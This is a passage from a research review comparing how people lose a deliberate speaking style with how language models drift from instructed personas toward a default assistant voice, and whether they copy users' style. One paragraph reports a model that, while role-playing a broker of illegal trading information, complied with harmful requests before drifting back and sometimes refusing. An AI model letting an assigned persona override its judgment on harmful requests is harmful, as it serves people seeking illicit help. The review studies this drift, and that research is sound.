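Sharma and Kathleen McCarthy then tested the effect of distraction directly. They recruited twelve students, aged 18 to 23, who had grown up in East or North London and used local pronunciations in conversation. The students had to sound like a BBC newsreader on national radio in every task, so the formality of the occasion stayed the same, but the tasks differed in how much else the students had to do.

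In one task, the students read an 80-word science story aloud, once without distraction and once while adding up numbers that a recorded voice spoke every two seconds. In the other, they read a longer story and retold it from memory, once without distraction and once while remembering the first five numbers they heard. Sharma and McCarthy offered £1 for a right answer, and only one student in twelve earned it in each of the distracted tasks. The students read more slowly while doing sums. All of them said retelling a story while remembering numbers was the most stressful part.

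The experimenters listened for two features of London speech. One is the glottal stop, a catch in the throat that replaces the t in words like "water" or "that". The other is th-fronting, which turns "think" into "fink". The distractions had little effect on either, though glottal stops at the ends of words became significantly more common when the students did sums while reading. The other comparisons for glottal stops showed differences in the same direction that were not statistically significant, and th-fronting showed only weak trends.

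Most of the students avoided th-fronting when they read, even when distracted. Nine of the twelve used it in the relaxed conversation at the end, but only two used it at all when they read without distraction, and two when they read while doing sums.

The test was too small to measure the effect accurately. One of the two reading passages had nine words that ended in the relevant kind of t, and the other had three, so a single word could change a student's rate by a third. But a large effect should still have shown up. Sharma and McCarthy conclude that distraction has a slight effect on style, and that the much bigger gap between people's formal and casual speech must come mostly from their sense of what suits the occasion.

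The students described a bigger change in their speech than the recordings showed. One, whom the paper calls Fiona, said that the numbers affected how she told the story and that she went from a reporter to "me talking to my friends". Another felt he was most formal in the last task, when he read without distraction, because the stressful part was over. Both knew which style they were supposed to use and could tell that they had moved away from it. But they were looking back, so their comments don't prove that they noticed each slip as it happened.

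The two features also came back differently once the students could relax. Glottal stops in the middle of words appeared as soon as the formal tasks ended, while th-fronting increased slowly and slightly. This shows that the features of a style don't all come and go together. But because the students had already stopped trying to sound like newsreaders, it doesn't show the order in which the features would fail in someone who was still making an effort.

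One result suggests that time may matter as well as distraction. Four of the students did the reading tasks last and finished with the easiest task, reading without any sums. In that task they used about as many glottal stops as in casual speech. Sharma and McCarthy suggest that people may relax late in a session when little is asked of them, and they advise other researchers to stop after two or three tasks. With four speakers and so few words, this is weak evidence against the idea that only a hard task brings the old style back.

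### Does a style wear off with time?

Few studies have followed a deliberate style through a speech or a session to see whether it weakens. The clearest report of a decline is in a study of American politicians, *Style-shifting in the U.S. Congress* (Hall-Lew, Starr and Coppock, 2012), which examined how members of the House of Representatives pronounced the second vowel of "Iraq" in a 2007 debate about sending more troops there. Speakers used either the "ah" of "father" or the vowel of "cat". Americans tend to associate the "ah" with correctness and education, as Hall-Lew, Coppock and Starr (2010) noted in *Indexing Political Persuasion*, an earlier study of the same word.

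According to the summary in Ochsner (2018), *Stylistic Variation and Stancetaking in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Democrats used the "ah" vowel more often and Republicans the vowel of "cat", but 13 Republicans and 23 Democrats used both. The Republicans who used both said "ah" more at the beginning of their speeches than at the end. They may have started out carefully and then relaxed into the pronunciation usual in their party.

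The vowel also marks a speaker's politics, which makes the decline hard to interpret. A speech might open with courtesies and build to its most partisan passage, and a Republican's vowels could change with the content even if the speaker's attention never lapsed. Ochsner reports that Hall-Lew and colleagues thought attention explained only part of the switching. They gave more weight to the position a politician was taking at each moment. For example, Ron Paul, a Republican, alternated between the two vowels throughout, which they saw as a way of placing himself between the parties.

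Speech scientists can look for fading more directly, because they often ask people to speak clearly, as if to someone with hearing loss. For *Within-session stability of acoustic features of conversational and clear speech*, Ferguson, Morgan and colleagues recorded ten young adults from Utah in two sessions, one in their conversational style and one in clear speech. In each session, the speakers did the same readings and picture descriptions four times. The researchers expected tiredness, boredom and familiarity to make the speech less careful, and worried that this might cancel out the effect of the instructions given at the start.

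The range of the speakers' pitch and the size of their vowel space, which reflects how distinctly a person pronounces different vowels, changed between the first round and the fourth. Speaking rate and typical pitch did not change significantly. If the instruction to speak clearly had been wearing off, clear speech should have changed more than conversational speech, but it did not do so significantly on any of the four measures. The difference in speaking rate was close to significant, and with only ten speakers the study could have missed a modest effect.

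Ferguson, Morgan and Hunter (2024), in *Within-talker and within-session stability of acoustic characteristics of conversational and clear speaking*, again compared repetitions of the same material in the two styles. They found that speech could change significantly from one repetition to the next, especially in the conversational style, but that these changes were smaller than the difference between the styles. If people's ordinary speech shifts over a session at least as much as their deliberate speech, then a difference between early and late recordings is weak evidence that the speaker is losing a style.

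Keeping up a style in conversation is very different from reading the same sentences four times. Lee and Baese-Berk (2018), in *Do speakers maintain clear speech throughout natural conversation?*, observe that most earlier research assumed that people who start speaking clearly continue to do so. Since clear speech takes extra effort, they suggest that speakers might begin clearly and slip back at some point. Their abstract describes a test in which listeners type what they hear in sentences from real conversations and rate how easy each one is to understand, but it gives no results.

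Their use of listeners was sensible, because acoustic measurements can miss a style altogether. *Lexical Diversity, Lexical Sophistication, and Predictability for Speech in Multiple Listening Conditions* (Baese-Berk, Drake and colleagues, 2021) describes later work by Lee and Baese-Berk in which listeners better understood speech from a situation that called for clarity, even though it did not differ significantly from ordinary talk in speed, pitch or loudness. Baese-Berk and colleagues also found that people choose different words when they expect a listener to have trouble. A speaker could therefore lose the careful wording and keep the careful pronunciation, or the other way round, and measuring only one would give the wrong answer about the style as a whole.

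### When more attention brings out the dialect

In all these cases, the careful style is the more standard or "correct" one. Rhys Sandow found the reverse in Cornwall, in south-west England, where people used more dialect when they were thinking about their words. Sandow tested 80 people from Camborne and Redruth on four everyday concepts that have local names, such as "emmet" for a tourist and "crib box" or "croust tin" for a lunch box.

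For casual speech, the participants raced against a clock to find 30 differences between pairs of pictures, which kept their attention on the puzzle. For careful speech, Sandow told them he was interested in their choice of words, then had them complete sentences by naming what they saw in a picture. Both tasks used the same picture for each concept. The participants produced 67 dialect words, 62 of them in the careful task. Everyone who changed style between the tasks shifted toward dialect in the careful one.

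Sandow attributes this to what he calls "attention to self". People who are aware of how they come across speak more like the person they would like to be, and for many Cornish people that person is recognisably local rather than educated or posh. Participants with a strong sense of Cornish identity used 1.20 of the dialect words on average, compared with 0.22 for the others.

Part of the effect may come from the experiment itself. The participants knew that the study was about Cornish dialect, and just before the careful task they heard that their words were of interest, so some may have offered dialect to be helpful. Sandow replies that they had learned the topic at the start and still used hardly any dialect in the first task. Knowing the topic therefore can't explain the effect alone, but being asked about words might still help explain it.

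The Cornish case contradicts the assumption that attention always makes speech more standard, but it may still be consistent with the idea that people need attention to keep up a style other than their usual one. Even in the careful task, dialect words made up only about a fifth of the answers, and several participants described them as words people now use to show they are Cornish. One remembered "croust" as very common in his childhood. If these people's everyday vocabulary is now mostly standard English, dialect takes effort for them, much as newsreading did for the London students.

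Other cases are harder to explain this way. Sandow cites research in Glasgow in which working-class teenagers used more non-standard pronunciations when reading word lists than in conversation, although their everyday speech was already local. The researchers thought the teenagers were setting themselves apart from a fieldworker who seemed posh. A few people in Labov's own New York data also shifted slightly the same way, and in 2001 he reported that 17% of speakers under 30 did so for one sound. Attention seems to strengthen whatever style a person is aiming at. An observer can't assume in advance which style that is, although with a language model the instruction specifies it.

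### Six predictions for language models

Applying these findings to models requires care with the word "attention". In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, attention weights are numbers that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They have little in common with a person's limited capacity to concentrate, and a model doesn't get tired or bored between replies. For a model, the nearest equivalent of doing sums while reading the news is probably having to answer a difficult question, or follow several other instructions, while keeping to the style. The predictions below depend on this comparison being close enough to be worth testing.

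1. Decay runs towards the default voice. This follows from the human evidence, as long as a model's default voice plays the part of a person's dominant style. Zakaria moved towards Indian English with both audiences, and the London students' few slips were towards their everyday speech. The prediction fails if a model takes on the user's manner instead, or some third manner.

2. Styles close to the default last longest. This is an extension, because none of these studies compared a style close to the speaker's own with a more distant one. There is some indirect support from research on bilingual people that Sharma and McCarthy cite, in which the effect of distraction on speech in a second language depends on how well the speaker knows it. A fair test has to leave out styles such as happy speech, which models often produce without being asked.

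3. Competing demands matter more than elapsed time. The human evidence supports only part of this. Zakaria's style gave way at demanding moments and showed no steady decline over ten minutes, and doing sums made the students slightly less formal. But none of these studies varied both demand and time in a way that would show which matters more, and the students who relaxed in their last, easiest task are a small piece of evidence on the other side. For a model, the comparison would be between a hard question early in the conversation and an easy one late in it. If the late, easy reply is the one that loses the style, length matters more than difficulty.

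4. Knowledge of the style survives its loss. This follows from the human evidence. Fiona could describe both the style she was supposed to use and the one she had slipped into, and Zakaria could not have returned to his American pronunciation within seconds if he had forgotten it. To test a model, a researcher can ask it to state its instruction just after a reply that broke it. A right answer would be a case of the recall-compliance gap, in which a model can state an instruction correctly and still does not follow it.

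5. A reminder restores the style. This is an extension, since nobody in these studies lost a style and then got it back after a reminder. The human evidence more directly suggests that a style comes back by itself when the distraction is over, as Zakaria's did. Experiments on reminders should therefore include conversations in which the questions simply become easier and nobody mentions the style. A model that recovers only when reminded would fit this prediction but would be less like a distracted person.

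6. Features of one style fade at different rates. For pronunciation in people, there is some evidence of this in the way glottal stops returned at once and th-fronting slowly, although that was after the students had stopped trying. Applying it to a model's vocabulary, grammar and tone is an extension. A model playing a sea captain might go on saying "aye" long after the rest of its sentences had turned into ordinary assistant prose. A judge who listened for the "aye" would report no decay, and one who rated the whole manner of the reply would report a great deal.

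## Do models return to a default voice?

When a model loses a character it was told to play, its replies become more like those it gives when it has no character to play. This supports the prediction that instructed styles decay towards the default voice. But long working sessions can move models away from their usual assistant manner, so the default may depend on the conversation.

### Fictional characters over 100 rounds

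Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, and HAL 9000, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Each model played every character in two types of dialogue. In one, the user interviewed the character with questions written by an OpenAI model, such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In the other, the user made practical requests, such as asking for a plan for four days in Lyon, taken from a collection of messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

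The researchers used a method called dialogue conditioning to test the models at many points without generating thousands of long dialogues. They generated each dialogue once and cut it off at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first message to the end. For a dialogue of 102 rounds, the cuts fall after rounds 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102. At each point, they added the same test questions, each as if it were the user's next message. One drawback is that a personality question after 90 rounds of recipes and travel plans is an abrupt change of subject, and a model might handle it differently from another recipe request.

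The researchers therefore also rated the replies within the dialogues. Scores for style, knowledge of the character and staying in character all fell as the dialogues went on, especially when the user wanted practical help. Each dialogue ran in two shuffled orders, so it is less likely that scores fell because the later questions suited the characters less. The difference between the two types of dialogue remained after controlling for the number of tokens. Larger models lost less of their character than smaller ones, though even the largest lost some of it.

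Falling scores show that the characters faded. To find out what replaced them, the researchers gave the models a personality test covering five traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. As the dialogues got longer, the models' results moved away from the characters' known profiles and towards the results the same models got with no character to play. The shift was stronger after practical requests than after interviews.

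The wording of the answers moved in the same direction. The researchers used a program to find groups of words typical of either in-character or ordinary answers given before any dialogue. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played Gaston, "Magnificent" was typical of the character, and "As", "an" and "AI" together were typical of the ordinary answers. As the dialogues went on, the characters' word groups became rarer and the ordinary ones more common. When the researchers ran the program again on answers from the end of the dialogues, it found 41% fewer word groups that distinguished in-character answers from ordinary ones.

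The program had identified the ordinary word groups before any conversation took place, so their increase shows that the growing similarity came from movement towards the voice of a fresh chat, rather than from both sets of answers moving towards some third manner. The models are unlikely to have picked up phrases like "as an AI" from people asking for recipes, so at least for the practical dialogues, reversion explains the change better than accommodation to the user.

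Answers to questions about a character's background or expertise got worse at about the same rate in both types of dialogue. The extra decline in practical dialogue therefore seems limited to the characters' manner and personality.

### Sarcasm softens and coldness warms

The sarcastic and cold styles in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* also moved towards the default. Models were told to mock the user's questions and be annoying in the sarcastic style, and to sound like an emotionless machine in the cold one. Each prompt included three sample dialogues. A general slide into flat, impersonal prose would explain the loss of sarcasm, but it would have left the cold style intact.

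The default voice also changed during these conversations. In DeepSeek-V3, the gap between cold and ordinary replies narrowed by 1.15 points on the seven-point scales, while the cold replies became 0.82 points warmer and more human-like. If the cold replies remained colder, the other 0.33 points must have come from the ordinary replies becoming less warm and human-like. By the same calculation, the ordinary replies account for 0.21 of the 0.73 points in GPT-4o mini and 0.29 of the 0.69 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash. With sarcasm, nearly all the narrowing in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini came from the sarcastic replies.

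These results are weaker evidence against accommodation than the practical dialogues are, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the user messages. A cold model that grew warmer might have been responding to how those simulated users wrote.

### Long working sessions change the default voice

Ding and colleagues assigned their models no speaking style and tested whether the ordinary assistant manner lasted through a long work session. They copied a real session up to a chosen point and added a question that required the model to set its task aside. After recording the answer, they discarded the copy so that no question could affect later answers. Their main test used five questions, such as "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?"

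A judge model scored each answer from 0 (not at all assistant-like) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For example, a model that named Python as its favourite language and praised it scored low. To control for length, the researchers also asked the questions after meaningless filler with the same number of characters and pattern of turns. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session, so a positive gap means the real content made the answers less assistant-like.

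In the main comparison, 23 models answered questions after parts of the same coding session, which contained 1,242 user messages. The gap was at least 0.30 points for 17 of them. The table shows five of the models, with scores averaged over 12 places in the session.

| Model | After filler | After real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
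| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A gap near zero can have different causes. Llama 3.3 70B kept the assistant manner after both kinds of text, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed little of it even after filler, which left little room for a decline.

Questions such as "Who are you?" produced only a small gap, and simple factual questions produced none in 21 of the 22 models tested. The changes were larger when a question invited the model to express a taste, a feeling or an opinion about the user. A model could therefore still identify itself as an AI system while talking about itself less cautiously than usual.

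The change often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily afterwards. Early in the session, some models changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was slightly smaller in the later parts than in the earlier ones.

Compaction did not reliably restore the assistant manner. Across 169 compactions, the average gap fell by 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.074 to a rise of 0.019. Ding and colleagues treat any change under 0.08 as negligible, but the average gap in this larger test, which used Claude Sonnet 5, was only 0.165 points. The interval therefore rules out a full reset on average, but still allows a partial one that removes almost half the gap.

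When Ding and colleagues swapped a session for an unrelated one, or shuffled its contents, the effect on Claude Sonnet 5 was about the same. This suggests that the kind of text matters more than the events of a particular session. The cause may not be coding specifically, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed in two sessions of writing and document work. Without a comparison with ordinary conversation of the same length, it is hard to tell whether any long, meaningful exchange would have the same effect.

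The size of the effect is much less certain than the figure of 17 models out of 23 suggests. When five judge models scored the Claude Sonnet 5 answers, their average gaps ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, so they disagreed even on the direction. They agreed that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 changed more than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In September 2026, tests of newer models gave a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. The effect therefore persists in some newer models, but at least one hardly shows it.

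Another problem with the main comparison is that models from nine other developers had to continue a session in which Claude had written the assistant's side, so some of their drift may be imitation of Claude's manner. Consistent with this, the same model drifted about twice as much in sessions from Anthropic's Claude Code as in sessions from OpenAI's Codex, although the two sets of sessions also came from different users and projects.

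### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measured the same kind of movement inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model produces text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They did the same with the model in its normal assistant manner. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

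v = a_assistant − mean(a_role)

Here a_assistant is the average activation when the model replies in its normal manner, and the mean is taken over the roles that the model fully adopted. The position of a reply's activations along v indicates how assistant-like the model's internal state is. The consultant and reviewer roles are close to the assistant, while the ghost and bard roles are far from it.

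To see how models move along this axis, the researchers gave them no role to play and held conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the user. The models being tested stayed within the assistant's normal range when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well outside it when the user was working through emotional problems or questioning them about AI consciousness. Technical questions and requests for instructions tended to produce replies near the assistant end, while emotional confessions and demands that the model describe its experience tended to produce replies far from it.

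Practical requests could also bring a model back from a role. In one example, a user told Qwen to act as a broker of illegal trading information. Questions about the broker's background moved the model further from the assistant end, and requests for explanations moved it back. After enough explanations, it returned to the normal range. It had complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs. This is consistent with models losing fictional characters faster in practical dialogues.

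The finding that coding keeps models in their assistant manner may not contradict Ding and colleagues, because the two studies measured different replies. Lu and colleagues measured the replies to the coding requests themselves, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with personal questions. A model could write code in the usual assistant manner and still talk more freely about its tastes when asked. The conversations also differed greatly in length, and the three models in the Assistant Axis study were mid-sized and don't represent the strongest systems.

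### Where models settle without a human

Most chatbots are trained for conversations in which a person keeps setting the direction. When two copies of a model talk to each other, no person is steering, so the style they settle into may show how the model tends to write on its own. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics. Different models' replies began close together in the 384-dimensional space, but over 20 turns they moved apart as each model moved towards its own region. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins", after physical systems that settle into the same state from different starting points.

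The pattern also appeared when the copies had no side to argue, so the debate roles did not cause it. Selected debates ended similarly when they were run again. The models also differed in recognisable ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented most on the conversation itself, Grok 4.1 disagreed most, and Nvidia's Nemotron was intense and highly agreeable.

The score that Ko and Geiping use to show that the regions are separate is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of its nearest neighbour, B, by the spread of the model's own end points. They take any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the score can be rewritten as

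S = 1 + (W_B + d²) / W_A

where W_A and W_B are the two models' spreads and d is the distance between their centres. Nothing in the fraction can be negative, so S can't fall below 1, and two models with identical end points would score 2. The eight reported scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of them are below 2. The repeated runs and the differences in manner are therefore better evidence of distinct regions than the score is.

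Ko and Geiping describe a more extreme case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges consisting mostly of symbols. Few people who use the model as an assistant would recognise this as its default voice. A model can therefore have one usual manner at the start of a chat and another that it reaches when no user guides the conversation.

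### One default or several?

A model may have a single default voice that it uses in a fresh chat and returns to whenever an instruction stops influencing it. This fits the characters' loss of distinctive wording well, but doesn't explain why the ordinary assistant manner also changes during therapy-like conversations, long working sessions and conversations between two copies of a model.

A model might instead have a different default for each kind of context. Ko and Geiping cite an argument by the writer nostalgebraist that training never fully defined the assistant as a character, so the model fills in the gaps from other patterns it has learned. If so, how it fills them could depend on whether the conversation so far resembles a help desk, a therapy session or two programmers working together. An instructed character would then fade towards the usual manner for that context. During practical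 tasks, this would look much like a return to the default voice of a new chat.

Models may also just continue in the style already in the transcript. This would explain why Claude's sessions affected other companies' models. It can't be the whole explanation, because a model playing Gaston has a transcript full of Gaston's replies and still loses the character.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the default voice varies with context. In these studies, the model's core identity as an AI assistant seems fairly stable, but its warmth, caution and willingness to express opinions seem less so. This would explain why a model that is losing an assigned character can start to sound more like an AI, while an ordinary assistant can start to sound less like one after hours of coding.

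A direct test would give the same long conversation to a model with an instructed style and to the same model without one. At the end, both would answer the same question, which the model would also answer in a fresh chat. Let F be the fresh answer, L the late answer without a style instruction and m the late answer with one, each represented as a point according to its style. Ko and Geiping's formula for the pull towards a partner can then be adapted to show where the faded style lies between the two defaults:

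λ = (m − F) · (L − F) / ‖L − F‖²

A λ near 0 would mean that the style had faded to the level of the fresh-chat default, and a λ near 1 that it had faded to the level of the default for that context. The calculation is useful only if F and L clearly differ and most of the instructed style has gone. Researchers would also need to repeat it with several styles and kinds of conversation.

Researchers could test for imitation by rewriting the assistant's earlier replies in a different style while keeping their content. If L changed to match the rewritten replies, the model would be continuing the transcript's style. If L stayed the same, the subject or type of conversation would be the more likely cause.

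### Do styles near the default last longer?

There is little good evidence that styles close to the default last longer, and some evidence against it. Happy speech and North American accents last well in voice models, but the models often produce them without being asked. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, sarcasm and coldness started at almost the same distance from DeepSeek-V3's default, yet sarcasm faded much more. Gemini's sarcasm started further from its default than any other style in the experiment but hardly faded.

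These comparisons cover only three models and two styles, rated on different scales, so they can't rule the prediction out. The Assistant Axis offers a better test, because researchers could measure each role's distance from the assistant before a conversation begins. For Qwen, a pirate is among the roles least like the assistant, and an interpreter is among the most similar. If the prediction is right, a model should stop playing the pirate sooner than the interpreter in identical conversations. The judge would have to check for traits that the model shows only when told to.

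### Does the kind of talk matter more than its length?

The type of conversation clearly affects how fast a character fades, and an accidental experiment with an AI agent shows how strong this effect can be. Fraile Navarro (*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, 2026) investigated why an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, had begun to refer to Paul as someone else. Because of a software fault, the system prompt included the agent's character description only at the start of a session. On later turns, the agent still had the earlier conversation but not the description.

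This is a loss of text rather than decay in the usual sense, but it shows how far the conversation alone can sustain a character. After a friendly exchange with a person, full of details about Paul, the agent showed no sign of losing the character in 20 tests. After a single automated check-in, a routine message asking whether anything needed attention, it failed all 10 tests, treating Paul as someone else in eight of them. The results were no worse after fifteen check-ins.

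When the agent lost the character, it usually went back to being Claude. Agents that seemed to behave normally could have done so too. In one version of the test, the user's message did not mention Paul by name, and none of the ten agents visibly broke character, but all ten said they were Claude when asked directly who they were. Fraile Navarro tested only one model. The friendly exchange also differed from the check-in in both content and source, so the experiment doesn't show which difference protected the character.

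These results support the prediction that what happens in a conversation matters more than its length, but not the reasoning behind it. The prediction was based on how people lose a style when a demanding task takes up their attention. Automated check-ins and requests for a shortbread recipe are easy to answer, but they are messages an assistant would normally handle, while an interview about Gaston suits Gaston's voice. The models may be responding to cues about which voice fits rather than struggling to do two things at once.

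Conversation length still has some effect, since the characters also faded in the interviews, where every question prompted the model to stay in character. To separate difficulty from these cues, researchers could ask an easy and a hard arithmetic question, which call for the same kind of help, at both the beginning and the end of the same conversation. If the style weakened more on the hard question, that would be much better evidence of something like human distraction.

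### How far the comparison with a vernacular holds

A model returning to its default voice resembles a person slipping back into their vernacular, except that the model learned most of that voice at the end of its training, whereas people learn their vernacular first. Some parts of the default voice are present earlier. When Lu and colleagues shifted the activations of base models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models more often completed "My job is to" with descriptions of supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. Later training seems to combine these existing characters and add the idea of being an AI.

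This research also doesn't show that the default voice is easier for a model in the way that a familiar accent is easier for a person. The default may be more probable, but with the same amount of preceding text, a standard transformer does about as much calculation to produce a word of assistant prose as a word of pirate talk. Sharma's idea of style dominance is a closer comparison than the vernacular because it doesn't require the dominant style to have been learned first, but it also depends on that style being easier for the speaker.

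Human and model voices also shift differently. Fareed Zakaria slipped towards Indian English with both of his audiences and usually recovered within seconds. The models' fictional characters faded over many rounds, and the voice that replaced a model's first one depended on the conversation. The comparison correctly predicts that an instructed character will tend to give way to a more usual voice, but it doesn't reliably show which voice that will be after a long conversation or what makes the model change.

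## Do models take on the style of the person they are talking to?

Chatbots repeat some of a user's wording from their first reply onward, but they rarely take on a user's slang or dialect. When two chatbots talk to each other, one sometimes ends up sounding like the other. A chatbot instructed to use a particular style could therefore drift toward the other speaker's style instead of its own default, though this seems less likely when the other speaker is a person.

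### How people adjust to their listeners

Allan Bell's theory of audience design holds that people shape their style mainly for their listeners and in response to them. Bell, in *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, describes the radio recordings from Auckland that led to the theory. Two New Zealand stations shared studios and newscasters, but the national station had a higher-status audience than the local one. Bell counted how often the newscasters pronounced "writer" so that it sounded like "rider". All four did so at clearly different rates on the two stations. The studio, the mix of topics and the attention they paid to their speech were the same, so Bell concluded that the audience made the difference. Nikolas Coupland objected that this is only an argument by elimination, and that another difference between the stations, which Bell hadn't considered, could be responsible.

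Coupland recorded a Cardiff travel agent making the same kind of adjustment face to face. The agent used the "rider" pronunciation more with lower-class clients, who used it more themselves, and less with higher-class clients.

People also borrow the speech of a group that isn't present, for example by putting on another accent. Bell calls this referee design. A model told to talk like a sea captain does something similar, since the user probably doesn't talk that way. Bell notes that such borrowings are usually brief, although some become established. The model's borrowed style may be just as brief, since only the instruction calls for it.

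The social psychologist Howard Giles developed a parallel account, accommodation theory, in the 1970s. Speakers may converge (become more like the other person), diverge (become less like them) or maintain their own style. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, say speakers make these choices to affiliate with others, keep their own identity or communicate efficiently. Bell cites work by Giles and a colleague in which listeners reacted badly to speakers who converged too much, perhaps because they seemed patronising or ingratiating.

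Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed in 2004 that much of this convergence happens automatically, through priming. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (Kandra, Demberg and Koller, 2025) explains that hearing a word or construction makes a person temporarily more likely to use it. Two people who keep priming each other will come to speak more alike, whether or not either wants the other's approval.

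According to *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026), accommodation theory predicts that speakers converge more towards higher-status varieties and may choose not to converge at all, while priming predicts convergence towards any variety. Priming has trouble explaining the pronunciation of Bell's newscasters, because no listener was talking to them and so they had no listener's pronunciation to copy.

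Abel and Babel reported in 2017 that pairs of people converged less when their joint task was harder. This is some evidence against the idea that convergence takes no effort. It also means that a demanding task may weaken both people's effort to keep up a deliberate style and their tendency to copy a partner. If models resemble people in this respect, a hard question should not make them copy the user's style more.

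### A formal model and a slangy user

Suppose a developer tells a model to write formally, but the user writes in slang. A model that reverts to its default style would end up writing ordinary assistant prose, while one that accommodates the user would end up writing slang. If the user wrote formally instead, it should make no difference to the reverting model, just as Fareed Zakaria slipped towards the same dominant style with both his audiences. The accommodating model should lose the formal style more slowly, because each message from the user gives it another example of formal writing.

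The early stages of reversion and accommodation would look the same with the slangy user, because assistant prose lies somewhere between formal writing and slang. Comparing the two users solves this problem. Suppose that the formality of a late reply, m, is a weighted average of the instructed style I, the default voice D and the user's style U:

m = w_I·I + w_D·D + w_U·U, where w_I + w_D + w_U = 1

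If the weights are the same for both users, subtracting one late reply from the other removes I and D, which leaves

w_U = (m_formal − m_slangy) / (U_formal − U_slangy)

For example, on an invented scale from 0 (slang) to 10 (very formal), the instruction might be at 9, the default at 6, the formal user at 9 and the slangy user at 2. If the late replies are at 7.5 with the formal user and 5.4 with the slangy one, the user's weight is 2.1/7, or 0.3. The remaining weights are 0.2 for the instruction and 0.5 for the default. Both reversion and accommodation occur here, but reversion is stronger.

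No published experiment appears to make this comparison with an instructed style. The available evidence comes from how models without a style instruction respond to different users, and from pairs of chatbots with different instructions.

### Matching in ordinary conversations

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, examined real conversations between people and ChatGPT in eight languages, with up to 5,000 conversations per language. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each feature, such as negative words like "not", the convergence score is

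P(reply has the feature, given that the previous message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

A score of zero means the previous message makes no difference. The table gives the average English scores for function words (grammatical words such as pronouns and articles) and for 100 common nouns. The last two rows come from conversations between people.

| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
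| ChatGPT to a user | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| A user to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People asking for technical support | 0.022 | 0.104 |

ChatGPT was 44 percentage points more likely than usual to use a noun if the user had just used it. In all eight languages, it converged toward its users more than they converged toward it, and the users converged about as much as people do with each other.

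These scores probably exaggerate how much ChatGPT matched its users' style. Blevins counted only English nouns that have a synonym, so that there would be a choice of word, but a programmer who asks about "code" will usually get an answer about "code". Length may also inflate the function-word scores. A long message contains more kinds of words than a short one, and if it also gets a longer reply, the two will share more features even when their styles differ.

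The timing of this adaptation doesn't fit a gradual loss of style very well. Blevins looked for trends over conversations of up to ten exchanges and found a significant one in 10 of 32 cases, some rising and some falling. Chen and colleagues, using a different method on 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, found that the model adapted strongly at the start and then levelled off, while users moved gradually towards the model in their use of pronouns. Blevins points out that two speakers can grow steadily more alike even if each reply matches the last message no more closely than before. But if the user's influence is about as strong at the start as later on, it can't explain on its own why a model follows a style instruction at first and then stops, because the instruction's influence would also have to weaken.

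Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models continue dialogues that people had written, taken from everyday conversations, film scripts and radio interviews. At each point, the researchers compared the model's line with the person's original line and with a random line from elsewhere. In 79% of the 48 combinations of model and source, the models reused words from the preceding turn significantly more than people did. They also matched its length more closely in 62.5%. The length result is less convincing because the researchers capped the models' lines at 40 tokens, which prevented the long answers that chatbots often give.

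A model also matches its own side of the conversation. In the same experiment, the models took over one speaker's part, and their first lines generally resembled that speaker's earlier lines more than the other speaker's. This was also true of the people. A model playing a sea captain may therefore keep up the voice partly by matching its own earlier replies, and lose it faster once those replies begin to sound like an assistant.

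Sentence structure converges less than vocabulary. In *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured sentence complexity in four ways, including how far apart related words are. On their combined measure of length and structure, user and model converged in 41% of 7,850 English conversations, compared with 47% when the researchers shuffled the turns, so real conversations converged less often than chance would predict. None of the four measures showed significant convergence between people and models. The overall pattern across the four measures did become more alike, but two speakers can have similar patterns without writing equally complex sentences.

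### Slang, dialect and formality

Kou and colleagues separated style from topic, which makes their results more useful for the case of the slangy user. They wrote 287 requests and produced several versions of each with the same content. The versions included formal English, informal English, British English, African American English and Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore). They then measured whether a model's reply changed with the version. If d is the density of a variety's features in a text, their convergence ratio is

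CR = (d in replies to the variety − d in replies to Standard English) / (d in requests in the variety − d in requests in Standard English)

A ratio of 0 means the replies don't reflect the user's variety at all, and 1 means they differ as much as the requests do. Phrases the model copied from the request don't count.

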